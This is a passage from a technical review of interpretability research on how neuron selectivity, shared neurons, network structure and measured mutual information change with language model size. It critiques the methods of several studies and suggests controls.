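2. Each feature has an isolation score s. In the neuron that carries the feature most cleanly, s is the variance due to that feature divided by the variance from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance.
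3. The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance times log(1 + s). If the variables are Gaussian, ½ log₂(1 + s) is the mutual information in bits between the feature and the neuron, so making an already clean neuron cleaner adds little.
4. The scores of all features can add up to at most κN, where κ is a constant, because the total variance of the activations grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

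Two models trained on similar data should isolate the same important features but mix the remaining ones differently. If a feature has a score of s in both models, its neurons in the two models have a correlation of s/(1 + s), or 0.75 for a score of 3. Features that score above some threshold therefore produce matching neurons.

The total benefit is highest when a little more isolation would help every partly isolated feature equally, which means that importance divided by (1 + s) is the same for all of them. This gives

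s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The budget determines the cutoff. With β = 2 and κ = 1, for example, N = (r₀ − 1)²:

| Neurons | Cutoff r₀ | Features with a score of at least 3 | Score of the tenth feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | 50 | 101 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 500 | 10,019 |

The number of features that can produce a match grows as the number of neurons raised to the power 1/β. When β is 2, a hundredfold increase in neurons gives ten times as many of these features, because most of the additional capacity goes into isolating important features more cleanly. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between 2.0 and about 1.4.

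The fit to the exponent isn't a strong test of the theory, because Dravid and colleagues didn't measure β separately, and any exponent below 1 would be consistent with some value of β. They also simulated networks of about 1,000 to 131,000 neurons, setting the neurons' isolation scores to the values the theory predicts, and recovered exponents within about 0.05 of the predicted ones. This shows that the matching procedure can detect such a pattern, but not that trained networks divide their capacity this way.

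The theory also treats different features as uncorrelated, which makes the calculation manageable but leaves out the most important factor for neuron groups. Real features often occur together, as French spelling and French grammar do, and such features can create groups of neurons that share information.

### A growing gap in selectivity

In the example, increasing the number of neurons a hundredfold raises the tenth feature's score about a hundredfold, while features beyond the cutoff remain fully mixed. The model therefore predicts that as networks grow, shared neurons will become more selective and other neurons will not. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

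To test it in language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with the vector that the final layer uses to score each token. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities over the vocabulary. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are extreme, so a high value means the neuron strongly affects a small set of tokens. In Pythia, the average rose with model size for shared neurons, while for other neurons it fell and stayed near zero. The gap between the two groups also widened with size in OPT and Qwen2.5.

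Some of the rise could be a selection effect. Suppose selectivity scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both a small and a large model, and matching picks out the most selective 20% of neurons in the small model but the top 8% in the large one. The average for shared neurons then rises from 90 to 96, and the average for the others rises from 40 to 46. In Pythia, the average for the others fell, so selection alone cannot explain the result, but it could exaggerate the gap. Comparing equal percentages of the best-matched neurons at each size would remove this effect.

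The type of text that activates shared neurons also changed with model size. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 contexts that most activated each neuron and compared their sources with those of the whole collection. As Pythia and Qwen2.5 models got larger, code and mathematics made up more of these contexts, relative to their share of the collection. Randomly chosen unshared neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the shift in Pythia did not come from larger models seeing more code.

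A shared neuron can be highly selective. Dravid and colleagues used one from Pythia-6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. An unshared neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection, because it responded to other web code as well. This is a hand-picked case at one model size, so it doesn't show how common such selective neurons are.

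The same exponents appeared in image models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, which makes an explanation specific to language unlikely. But DINOv3, a family of image models, didn't show a steady increase in matches, although its predecessor DINOv2 followed the trend. DINOv3's training adds constraints on intermediate representations, so the power law may depend on how a model is trained as well as on its size.

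### Suppressing selective neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, start from the observation that neurons become less selective in larger models. They suggest this change helps larger models perform better. If so, suppressing selective neurons in a smaller model might induce emergence, a rapid gain in performance that normally appears only above a certain size.

Their measure of selectivity compares a neuron's output z on one input with its average z̄ and variance S²:

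score = (z − z̄)² / S²

Researchers sampled 1,000 neurons at random from each of six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The inputs came from labelled collections, such as texts in nine natural languages or nine types of code. For each neuron, they found the label with the highest average score and measured how much the scores for that label differed from the scores for all inputs. The difference shrank as the models grew, except for an irregular result for the 70-million-parameter model on code.

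This doesn't conflict with the results for Rosetta Neurons, because a random sample consists mostly of unshared neurons. Suppose 20% of the neurons in a small model are shared and have an average selectivity of 2, while the others average 0.5. The overall average is 0.8. If only 8% are shared in a larger model, with an average of 4, and the others average 0.4, the overall average falls to about 0.7 even though the shared neurons are twice as selective.

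Broad labels could also make neurons in larger models seem less selective than they are. A neuron that responds only to French legal phrases is more specialised than one that responds to all French text, but it is inactive on most French text, so it may get a lower average score for the label "French". Narrower labels would show whether larger models have fewer selective neurons or more finely specialised ones.

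The two studies differ on whether selective neurons are useful. In the capacity model, isolating an important feature reduces prediction error, so suppressing the neuron that carries it should make the model worse. Wang and colleagues penalized high scores among the top 2% of units in two middle layers during training. These units were outputs of transformer blocks, which are residual-stream coordinates and not neurons in the sense used here. The table gives the percentage-point change in average accuracy on three question-answering tests, compared with normal training. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, serves as a control.

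| Pythia model | Dropout, no examples | Suppression, no examples | Dropout, five examples | Suppression, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | −0.2 | +1.1 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| 410M | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| 2.8B | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

The gains are small and don't increase with model size, and in one comparison dropout did just as well. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, suppression lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. The models trained for only a tenth of the usual number of steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the potential to induce emergence still needs validation, and none of these results resembles a sudden gain.

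Separately suppressing equal numbers of shared and unshared neurons would test the disagreement directly. The capacity model predicts more damage from suppressing the shared ones.

### Networks built from weights

Matching and selectivity describe neurons individually. An older study, Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, looked at how neurons connect. It treats neurons as nodes and the weights between successive layers as links, and a strong weight makes two neurons close. The distance along a path with k links is

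distance = Σ 1/|w| + k⁵

where w is the weight of each link, and the distance between two neurons is that of the shortest path. A direct link with a weight of 0.1 gives a distance of 11. A path through an intermediate neuron, with two weights of 0.5, gives 2 + 2 + 32 = 36.

The analysis then measures how each neuron's neighbourhood grows. It counts the neurons within a radius r and fits the count to r^D, where D is the fractal dimension. If doubling the radius quadruples the count, D is 2. A network in which every neuron has the same D has a uniform structure. If D varies, the network is multifractal, and a spectrum summarises the variation:

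1. For each neuron, divide the number of neighbours within radius r by its total number of neighbours, which gives a fraction p.
2. Raise every p to a power q and add up the results. A large positive q emphasises neurons with crowded surroundings at short range, and a negative q emphasises those with sparse surroundings.
3. Find the exponent τ(q) with which this sum grows as r increases.
4. Calculate α, the slope of τ at each q, and f = qα − τ. The spectrum is the graph of f against α.

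If every neuron has D = 2, α is 2 for every q and the spectrum is a single point. If half the neurons have D = 1.5 and half have D = 3, α approaches 1.5 for large positive q and 3 for large negative q, so the spectrum has a width of 1.5. Xiao and colleagues interpret the width as heterogeneity, meaning how much the neurons' surroundings vary. They interpret the position of the peak as irregularity, so a shift to the left means a more orderly network.

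They applied this to Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters at different stages of training. They sampled 64 neurons per layer to keep the calculation manageable, and averaged the results over ten samples.

| Model size | Width during training | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | Rises steadily | Moves slightly right |
| 31M | Rises steadily | Moves slightly left, then little change |
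| 160M to 410M | Rises steadily | Moves left until about step 35,000 |
| 1B and above | Rises until about step 35,000, then levels off | Moves left until about step 35,000 |

They combined the two measures into a "degree of emergence", which is the relative change in width multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the initial peak position to the current one. It was low for all models after 512 training steps, but after 53,000 steps it increased roughly with the logarithm of model size. During training, it rose with accuracy on benchmarks such as LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

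The correlation with accuracy during training is weak evidence that the structure produces the ability, because almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy. The trend with size also leaves out the 14M and 31M models. Xiao and colleagues didn't calculate the degree of emergence for these models because the models' networks hadn't become consistently more orderly.

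Another problem is that the distance formula depends on the overall scale of the weights. Halving every weight in the example raises the direct distance from 11 to 21, but the two-link distance only from 36 to 40. The second path goes from more than three times as long as the first to less than twice as long, although the relative strengths of the links haven't changed. Wider models usually start with smaller weights, so the spectrum could change with size for this reason alone. Comparing each model with its own starting point reduces the problem, but weights can also grow at different rates during training. Rescaling the weights to the same typical size in every model would be a better correction. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would show whether the result depends on which neurons they connect.

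Even a robust result would describe possible interactions rather than actual ones. The analysis uses no text, so it can place two neurons close together even if they are never active at the same time. It also links neurons only to those in the next layer, although they can affect later layers directly.

### Networks built from activity

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin built co-activation networks for the 270-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. The nodes are learned transcoder features, not neurons, and each MLP layer has 16,384 of them in both models. They recorded the features' activations on 1 million tokens of educational web text and analysed each layer as a separate network.

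Both models reportedly have four properties also found in the cerebral cortex: small-world structure, modular communities, a few highly connected hubs, and differences between the network of physical connections and the network of activity. The values were similar in the two models.

Using the same number of features in both models avoids many of the distortions that come from comparing graphs of different sizes, but it may also hide real differences, because a dictionary of fixed width can represent only a limited part of what a larger model has learned. Shabalin and Piotrowski's Gemma comparison showed that the kind of features in such a dictionary can change with model size. Deng and Jin compared only two models, less than fourfold apart in parameters, so their similar values don't rule out a slow trend. Liu and colleagues found that template networks were harder to find in larger models,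 and their result may therefore differ from these because of the units and methods used rather than the models themselves.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, ask whether small-world structure goes along with better reasoning. A small-world network has tight local clusters but also short paths between distant nodes. Here the nodes are attention heads, and the graph is built in four steps:

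1. Have the model answer a set of questions from DRE-Bench, a test of fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.
2. For each head and question, average the head's query vectors over the tokens of the answer. (A query vector determines which earlier tokens a head attends to.)
3. Measure how closely the query vectors of every two heads vary together across the questions.
4. Link a fixed percentage of the pairs, starting with the most similar.

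They then calculated a small-world index from the clustering coefficient C and the global efficiency E, which is the average of one divided by the path length between two nodes:

index = (C / C_random) × (E / E_random)

The random values come from graphs in which every head keeps its original number of links. If clustering is 5 times its random value and efficiency is 0.9 times its random value, the index is 4.5.

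Later training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B generally had a higher index and a lower prediction error on the correct answers. Different language models showed the same relationship, as did graphs built from MMLU questions. Huang and colleagues kept the questions used to build the graphs separate from those used to measure performance, so overlap between them cannot explain the relationship.

The checkpoints all have the same number of heads, so graph size can't explain the change during training. But as with the multifractal measure, performance and structure could both be changing with training time without either affecting the other. Comparing different models adds another problem, because better models are often larger. Linking a fixed percentage of pairs helps, because the clustering coefficient of a simple random graph is then about equal to that percentage at any size. It doesn't remove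 other effects of size, such as those of greater depth. Comparing models of equal size but different ability would separate reasoning from size more clearly.

Huang and colleagues also studied which heads matter most in Llama 3.2 3B. Among the 25% of heads with the largest estimated effect on prediction error, 89% had their links concentrated in relatively few communities, compared with 37% of the other heads. When the researchers pruned six models and spared more of the weights in heads with concentrated links, perplexity was up to 20% lower than with other ways of distributing the pruning. These results suggest that a head's position in the network helps predict its importance, but they don't show whether a more small-world network makes a model reason better.

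### What stays the same when researchers intervene

A circuit is a set of components and connections that performs a particular task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits in Pythia models of different sizes. For several simple tasks, small and large models used the same algorithm, but larger models tended to use more components for it. The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and simple tasks may not reveal algorithms that only larger models learn.

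Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, found that the function of some neurons changes. They trained four transformers from scratch on the same Wikipedia text and tested whether the models represent semantic roles (who did what to whom). In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent and the park is the location.

| Model | Layers | Parameters without embeddings | F1 with frozen layers | F1 after full fine-tuning |
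|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 0.4 million | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| Small | 4 | 3.2 million | 39.6% | 53.3% |
| Base | 6 | 18.9 million | 43.6% | 63.8% |
| Medium | 8 | 56.7 million | 44.7% | 65.8% |

The F1 score measures how much the predicted words overlap with the correct answer. With frozen layers, the models could adapt only their token embeddings and a simple output layer. Untrained networks adapted the same way scored 24% to 26%, so all four models had learned something about roles from predicting text.

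Griffiths and Musolesi then identified neurons that respond selectively to one role and ablated them. Neurons selective for agents were important for the task in the smallest models, but the largest models did better without them. Neurons selective for time expressions were important at every size. Activations were more strongly correlated among neurons for the same role than between neurons for different roles, and this difference was generally larger in deeper layers.

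Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models represent roles in a more distributed way. That would explain why a few agent neurons become less important, much as removing a single French neuron did little damage in Gurnee and colleagues' largest model. It doesn't fully explain interference, where removing the agent neurons improves the result, because removing them should make no difference if other neurons had merely taken over their function. The larger model may have learned a different way to identify agents that conflicts with the signal from these neurons, or the neurons may also respond to something else that leads the model to make errors. Ablating them one at a time and then together would show whether the interference comes from a few neurons or from the group.

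The change may also be due to training rather than size. The training text contains about 103 million tokens, roughly 260 per non-embedding parameter for the smallest model but fewer than 2 for the largest. With embeddings, the largest model has about 80 million parameters, close to the smallest models in most of the other studies. Repeating the ablations in Pythia would show whether agent neurons still interfere in models up to a hundred times larger. Pythia's training checkpoints would also help separate the effects of size and training.

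## How measured mutual information changes with size

In published measurements on language models, mutual information sometimes rises with model size, sometimes falls, and in one case rises and then falls. Researchers have also measured it between different pairs of variables: a neuron and the position in the text, a layer and the words it represents, one layer and the next, and the two halves of a document.

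### Between neurons

To find out whether neurons share more information in larger models, a researcher would estimate the mutual information between neurons or neuron groups in every model of one family, with shuffled and untrained controls at each size. Five studies come close to this, but none made that measurement.

| Study | What it compared | Why it doesn't give the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Dravid and colleagues | Correlations between neurons in two different models | Doesn't compare neurons within a model |
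| Griffiths and Musolesi | Correlations between neurons selective for semantic roles | Covers only very small models |
| Deng and Jin | Co-activation of learned features in Gemma 3 | Covers two sizes, and features instead of neurons |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Synergy and redundancy between attention heads | Rescales every model's values to run from 0 to 1 |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Residual-stream coordinates at successive steps | Covers one model |

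None of the five studies shows whether neurons share more or less information as models grow. Dravid and colleagues have the most suitable recordings for measuring this, which would require comparing neurons within each of their models.

### Between a neuron and its position in the text

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, measured how much a neuron's activity depends on where a token is in the text. They studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is on when its activation is above zero and off otherwise. They ran the models on texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code, and recorded how often each neuron was on at each position. If fₚ is that frequency at position p, and f is the frequency over all positions, the mutual information is

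I = (1/2048) Σₚ [ fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f)) ]

A neuron's mutual information with position ranges from 0 bits, for a neuron that is on at 10% of tokens regardless of position, to 1 bit, for a neuron that is on throughout the first half of every text and off throughout the second. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if this mutual information was above 0.05.

In models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, the most common positional neurons switch on and off repeatedly along the text. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten strong examples. Their active ranges are similar but shifted, so together they cover every position and none is redundant. Larger models have no such neurons. Their positional neurons follow broader patterns, such as staying off over one stretch of the text. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less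 on absolute position.

The larger models may have had too little training to develop these neurons. Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter model and found no oscillating neurons after 50,000 or 150,000 batches, but found them after 300,000. The OPT models trained on about 180 billion tokens, or about 1,440 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and fewer than 3 for the largest.

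The cutoff of 0.05 also makes counts of positional neurons hard to compare across model sizes. A neuron that is on only at the first ten positions perfectly detects the start of a text, but its entropy is only 0.045 bits, so its mutual information with position cannot reach the cutoff. Active neurons in larger OPT models are on less often, so the same cutoff may exclude more of them. Dividing each neuron's mutual information by its entropy would correct for this.

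Voita and colleagues searched more than 20 million tokens and found that over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model were never on. These "dead" neurons were confined to the first half of the network and were more common in larger models. Some of them may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

Dead neurons would greatly lower the average mutual information between neurons, because a variable that never changes has no mutual information with any other. If 70% of a layer is dead, only 9% of its pairs contain two live neurons. The average over all pairs is then about an eleventh of the average over live pairs, even if the live neurons are as closely related as in a smaller model.

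Larger models also had more neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron counted as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it was on at least 95% of the times those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 of them, usually responding to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Two detectors for different words are never on together, so if each is on at 0.1% of tokens, their mutual information is only about a millionth of a bit.

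The 350-million-parameter model in the OPT family is an exception to the trend. It has no dead neurons, and its neurons are not specialised for a few tokens as those in the other OPT models are. It applies layer normalisation after the attention and MLP blocks, while the others apply it before. A design change can therefore affect neurons more than a change in size.

Dravid and colleagues later found that shared neurons become more selective with size in OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5, which fits the growing number of token detectors. The results on dead and positional neurons are harder to apply to newer models. Llama 3's gated neurons rarely output exactly zero, so it has no direct equivalent of dead neurons. Llama 3 also handles position inside its attention heads, instead of adding a position vector to each token as OPT does.

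### Between a representation and the text

More than 80% of the token detectors in OPT push the residual stream away from the token they detect. If larger models remove the current token's identity more thoroughly, their representations should contain less information about it. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, measured this in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using 256,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The estimator treats a layer's whole vector as one variable:

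1. Rescale each token's vector to length 1.
2. Choose 50 random points on the sphere of all vectors with length 1.
3. Calculate the cosine between the vector and each point, multiply it by 100, and apply the softmax function, which turns the results into weights that add up to 1.
4. Average the weights over all tokens and calculate the entropy of the average.

The entropy is high if the vectors point in many directions and low if they cluster. To measure how much information a label gives about the vectors, Conklin subtracts the entropy among tokens with the same label from the entropy among all tokens. The labels are the current token, the current token and the one before it (a bigram), and the current token and the two before it (a trigram). None of these labels completely determines the vector, because the vector also depends on earlier text. The measurement therefore avoids the problem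 that a layer is a deterministic function of its full input.

Suppose the total entropy is 4 bits, and knowing the token explains 2 bits, knowing the bigram explains 2.8, and knowing the trigram explains 3.2. Token information is then 50% of the entropy, the bigram adds 20%, the trigram adds another 10%, and 20% remains unexplained.

In larger Pythia models, the token share was smaller, and the shares for bigrams, trigrams and unexplained variation were larger. One figure caption in the thesis gives the opposite direction for tokens, but the figure's heading and the main text both state that larger models use more of the space for context. A smaller token share doesn't necessarily mean less token information. If the total entropy in the example rose from 4 to 5 bits while token information stayed at 2 bits, the token share would fall from 50% to 40%.

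A model's width affects this estimator. Two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in 128 dimensions, the width of the smallest model, but only 0.014 in 5,120 dimensions, the width of the largest. The estimator multiplies these by 100, giving 9 and 1.4. In the small model, a point with a typical positive cosine then gets several thousand times the weight of a point at right angles to the vector, but in the large model it gets only four times the weight. This makes the large model's weights more even and its entropy higher, even for a single vector.

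The entropy of whole layers rose steadily with model size. Conklin warns that these values aren't comparable across widths, and based the results about shares on blocks of 32 coordinates instead. The entropy of these blocks rises at first but starts to fall in the largest models, and the 12-billion-parameter model has a value close to that of the 14-million-parameter model. Using blocks of equal size removes the direct effect of width, but rotating the axes of the residual stream would put different information in each block and could change the result.

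Conklin's formula also gives every label equal weight, whereas mutual information weights each label by its frequency, so a rare trigram counts as much as a common one. A trigram that occurs only once has a single vector with nothing to vary from, so it appears to explain nearly all the variation in the vectors. Since every Pythia model processed the same sentences, this probably affects how large the shares are more than whether they rise or fall with model size.

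### Width, depth and training

Conklin tested width and depth separately in BERT models, which predict missing words from the text on both sides. One set of models had a width of 768 and 2 to 12 layers. The other had 12 layers and widths from 128 to 768.

| Measure | Greater width | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of information about context | Rises strongly | Rises less |
| Unexplained share | Little clear change | Rises strongly |
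| Separation of different tokens | Falls | Falls |
| Separation of different bigrams and trigrams | Rises | No clear change |

Separation measures how little the vectors for different labels overlap. The unexplained share could contain grammar and meaning that short word sequences don't capture, or it could be noise. BERT models are small and were trained on a different task, so these results may not apply to Pythia. Comparing Pythia models of equal depth would test the effect of width directly.

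The change with size also resembles a change during training. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, vectors first came to reflect the current token, then became more dependent on context over most of training. A larger model might therefore have more information about context because it has learned faster. Comparing models at equal loss would show whether a difference remains.

*Learning is Forgetting*, a 2026 follow-up led by Conklin, corrected the scale by adjusting the multiplier to each model's width, and corrected the averages by weighting labels by frequency. It used 100 points. In OLMo 2, the 1-billion-parameter model again had more information about tokens and less about context than the 7-billion and 32-billion models. This is the best-supported size trend among these measurements, because the same difference appeared in a second model family with a better estimator.

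The follow-up also compared each layer's information about the preceding text with its information about the following text. A representation is efficient by this measure if most of what it retains about the past also predicts the future. For example, a representation with 0.4 units of information about the past and 0.3 about the future has a ratio of 0.75. In the 7-billion and 32-billion OLMo 2 models, both quantities rose at first, then information about the past fell and the ratio moved towards 1, the efficient limit. The 1-billion model completed the initial rise but then drifted slowly away from that limit.

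Pythia shows the reverse pattern, so this result does not mean that only large models compress. The table also includes SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters and an unusually long training run.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia-1.4B | 214 | Compresses |
| OLMo 2 1B | About 4,000 | Drifts away from the limit |
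| SmolLM2 1.7B | About 6,500 | Compresses somewhat but doesn't approach the limit |

The paper attributes the result for Pythia-6.9B to too little training. Too little training cannot explain the result for OLMo 2 1B, which had seen 214 tokens per parameter early in its run and still didn't later compress as Pythia-1.4B did. For that model, the paper suggests that a small model may be unable to compress a training collection as large as OLMo 2's. Training models of several sizes on several amounts of the same data would distinguish between the two explanations.

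Across 47 models from six families, those with less token-level information about the preceding text tended to score higher on benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.38. The ratio's correlation with benchmark scores was 0.52. Neither correlation measures how neurons divide the information, because the estimator uses only the direction of the whole vector.

### Between successive layers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, report a much steeper rise. Their measure, Information Emergence, compares the vectors entering and leaving a layer:

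E = I(input; output) for the full sequence − average I(input; output) for single tokens

For "large language model", the first term uses the vectors at "model" after the network has read all three words. For the second term, the network reads each word alone. A positive value indicates that the layer transmits more information about the sequence than about an isolated word. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model extracts meaning.

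One of their tests used lists of four different countries from a set of 25, such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia,". There are 303,600 possible lists. They estimated mutual information with MINE, which trains a critic network. The table gives these estimates next to the largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of different lists.

| Countries read | Largest possible value (bits) | GPT2-large | GPT2-XL | Gemma 2B | OpenLlama 3B |
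|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 44.1 | 52.3 |

After one country, all four models are at the limit. After four countries, they are all far above it, and larger models exceed it by more. Subtracting the single-token term can only lower a value, so the limit applies whether or not these figures include the subtraction.

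The true mutual information should also be the same for every model. The layers are deterministic, so if each list produces different vectors, the mutual information equals the entropy of the lists, which is 18.2 bits after four countries. The differences in the last row therefore come from the estimator.

This could result from how the published algorithm works. It shuffles the vectors once, trains the critic on the same real and shuffled pairs for up to 10,000 rounds, and keeps the highest estimate. With no held-out data, the critic can memorise which pairs are real, which pushes the estimate up without limit. The critic also grows with the width of the vectors, so it can memorise more in wider models.

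Chen and colleagues also tested eight models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, on simple arithmetic. Information Emergence rose sharply between 1 and 10 billion parameters, roughly where accuracy also improved. But the models come from several families, so they differ in more than size. The plotted scale also runs to 250, although three two-digit problems, the most in any prompt, can carry only about 40 bits.

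The measure may still detect a real effect. In GPT2-XL, the estimate after seven tokens was 17.3 bits for ordinary sentences and 11.6 bits for the same words in random order. Shuffling words doesn't make sentences less varied, so the true mutual information shouldn't fall. Vectors from different layers may be easier for the critic to match when the text is coherent. That effect could be worth studying, but it isn't evidence that larger models transmit more information.

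### Between languages

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) come closer to studying neuron groups in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, where they examined whether the same MLP neurons respond to a concept in different languages. They tracked changes over training rather than across model sizes, following BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, from step 1,000 to step 400,000. They also checked their main findings on the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM and trained their own 257-million-parameter model to get more frequent checkpoints.

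For each of 200 concepts, such as "house" or "earthquake", they collected sentences with and without the concept and translated them. They then scored how well each neuron's highest activation in a sentence predicted the concept's presence, giving each concept a list of neuron scores in each language. If the same neurons detect "house" in English and Spanish, the two lists correlate.

The correlations were weak early in training and much stronger by the end. Riemenschneider and Frank tracked the mutual information between a concept's representations in two languages over the same checkpoints. When they activated neurons they had identified from Spanish text, the trained model produced English text about the same concept. This shows that the shared neurons affect the output, which a correlation alone could not show.

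They attribute the sharing to limited capacity, which forces a model to reuse neurons instead of storing each concept separately for every language. If so, a larger model should share less at the same stage of training, because it has more capacity. Finding the same pattern in two BLOOM models doesn't test this prediction. A test would need to compare the amount of sharing in models of several sizes trained on the same languages and data.

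### Between parts of a text

The clearest scaling law for mutual information concerns text itself. *L²M* divides a passage of L tokens in half and measures how much the first half reveals about the second. This information grows roughly as a power of the length:

I(first half; second half) ∝ L^β

where β is between 0 and 1. If β were 0.8, a passage ten times as long would have about 6.3 times as much information between its halves. Earlier estimates of β ranged from about 0.5, from passages of up to 100 characters, to 0.95, from compression algorithms applied to millions of tokens.

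The method uses a language model to estimate how predictable the second half is with and without the first:

I ≈ average of [ log q(second half | first half) − log q(second half) ]

where q is the probability the model assigns. Suppose the true value is 100 bits. If the model's predictions cost 10 bits more than necessary without the first half and 30 bits more with it, the estimate is 80 bits. A model that uses long contexts poorly therefore gives a low estimate, which would account for the lower values from the smaller Llama 3.1.

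The mutual information between two individual tokens instead falls as the distance between them grows. The paper constructs two sets of Gaussian variables in which this decline is identical, but the information between halves grows as a power of the length in one set and only logarithmically in the other. Pairwise values therefore don't determine how much information two larger blocks share, whether the blocks consist of tokens or neurons.

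To predict the second half of a text well, a model has to carry forward what the first half reveals about it. The scaling law therefore implies that the model's memory of past text must grow at least as fast as L^β. A transformer stores vectors for every earlier token, so its memory grows in proportion to L, which is fast enough. A state space model compresses the past into a state of fixed size, so it needs a larger state for longer texts.

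This requirement concerns the total information a model stores, not how its neurons share it.

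## What a trend in mutual information can and cannot show

Even with a sound estimator and fair comparisons, a clear rise or fall in the mutual information between neurons across a model family does not by itself show how the neurons' roles change with model size. A rise might suggest that neurons coordinate more in larger models, and a fall that they are more specialised. Researchers also treat shared information as a sign of a shared concept, and information in a layer as a sign that the model uses it. All four conclusions could be true, but each needs evidence beyond mutual information.

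### Rising information and coordination

Neurons that take part in the same computation usually have related activations. Mutual information is zero when activations are independent, so if it rises with model size, the activations in larger models are further from independent. But this can happen without any neuron affecting another, because neurons that respond to a common input also share information.

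Within one MLP layer, mutual information between neurons can come only from common input. All the neurons read the same residual-stream vector and pass their outputs only to later layers, so none can influence another while the model reads a text. Suppose two neurons follow the same property of the text, and each adds an unrelated signal. If all three signals are Gaussian with variance 1, the neurons have a correlation of 0.5 and share 0.21 bits. If the variance of the unrelated signals falls to 0.25 in a larger model, the correlation rises to 0.8 and the mutual information to 0.74 bits. This increase occurs because each neuron follows the property more closely, even though neither affects the other.

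An obvious remedy is to condition on the input X and see what information remains:

I(A;B|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|B,X)

If X is only the shared property, the result for these two neurons is zero, as it should be. But the result is zero for every pair of neurons in the network if X is the whole text, even a pair where B is in a later layer and copies A. Activations are deterministic, so the text already determines the value of A, and B gives no further information about it.

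An intervention can separate the two cases. Let A be an on/off neuron that is on half the time. The researcher turns A on or off at random, regardless of the text, and calculates the mutual information between the chosen value and B's response. The table gives the results in bits.

| Arrangement | Recorded activations | Given the whole text | A set at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
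| A and B copy the same property of the text | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Drawing A's values from its usual range keeps each value realistic, but the combination with the rest of the network may never occur in normal use. The intervention also always gives a result of zero for two neurons in the same layer, although they can still work together by jointly affecting the output. Detecting that joint effect requires ablating both neurons together.

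### Dependence on the choice of axes

The mutual information between two variables can also change when the pair as a whole carries the same information. Take two independent Gaussian variables, X with variance 4 and Y with variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

U = (X − Y)/√2

V = (X + Y)/√2

Both new variables have a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Their correlation is therefore 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, which gives them 0.32 bits of mutual information, although X and Y have none. Rotating back recovers X and Y exactly, so the new pair carries as much information about any third variable as X and Y do together.

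The effect grows as the variances become more uneven. With variances of 16 and 1, the rotated variables have 1.09 bits of mutual information, and with equal variances they have none. A trend in mutual information between residual-stream coordinates could therefore just mean that the variance of activations becomes more uneven across directions as models grow.

MLP neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. If the inputs to two ReLU neurons are 0 and −1, both neurons output 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives 0.71 and −0.71, and the outputs are 0.71 and 0. No later matrix can turn two zeros into 0.71 and 0, so the next layer cannot undo the rotation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), drawing on an analysis in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), describes the changes that ReLU does permit,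 which are reordering the neurons and multiplying them by positive numbers. Neither changes the mutual information between a given pair of neurons.

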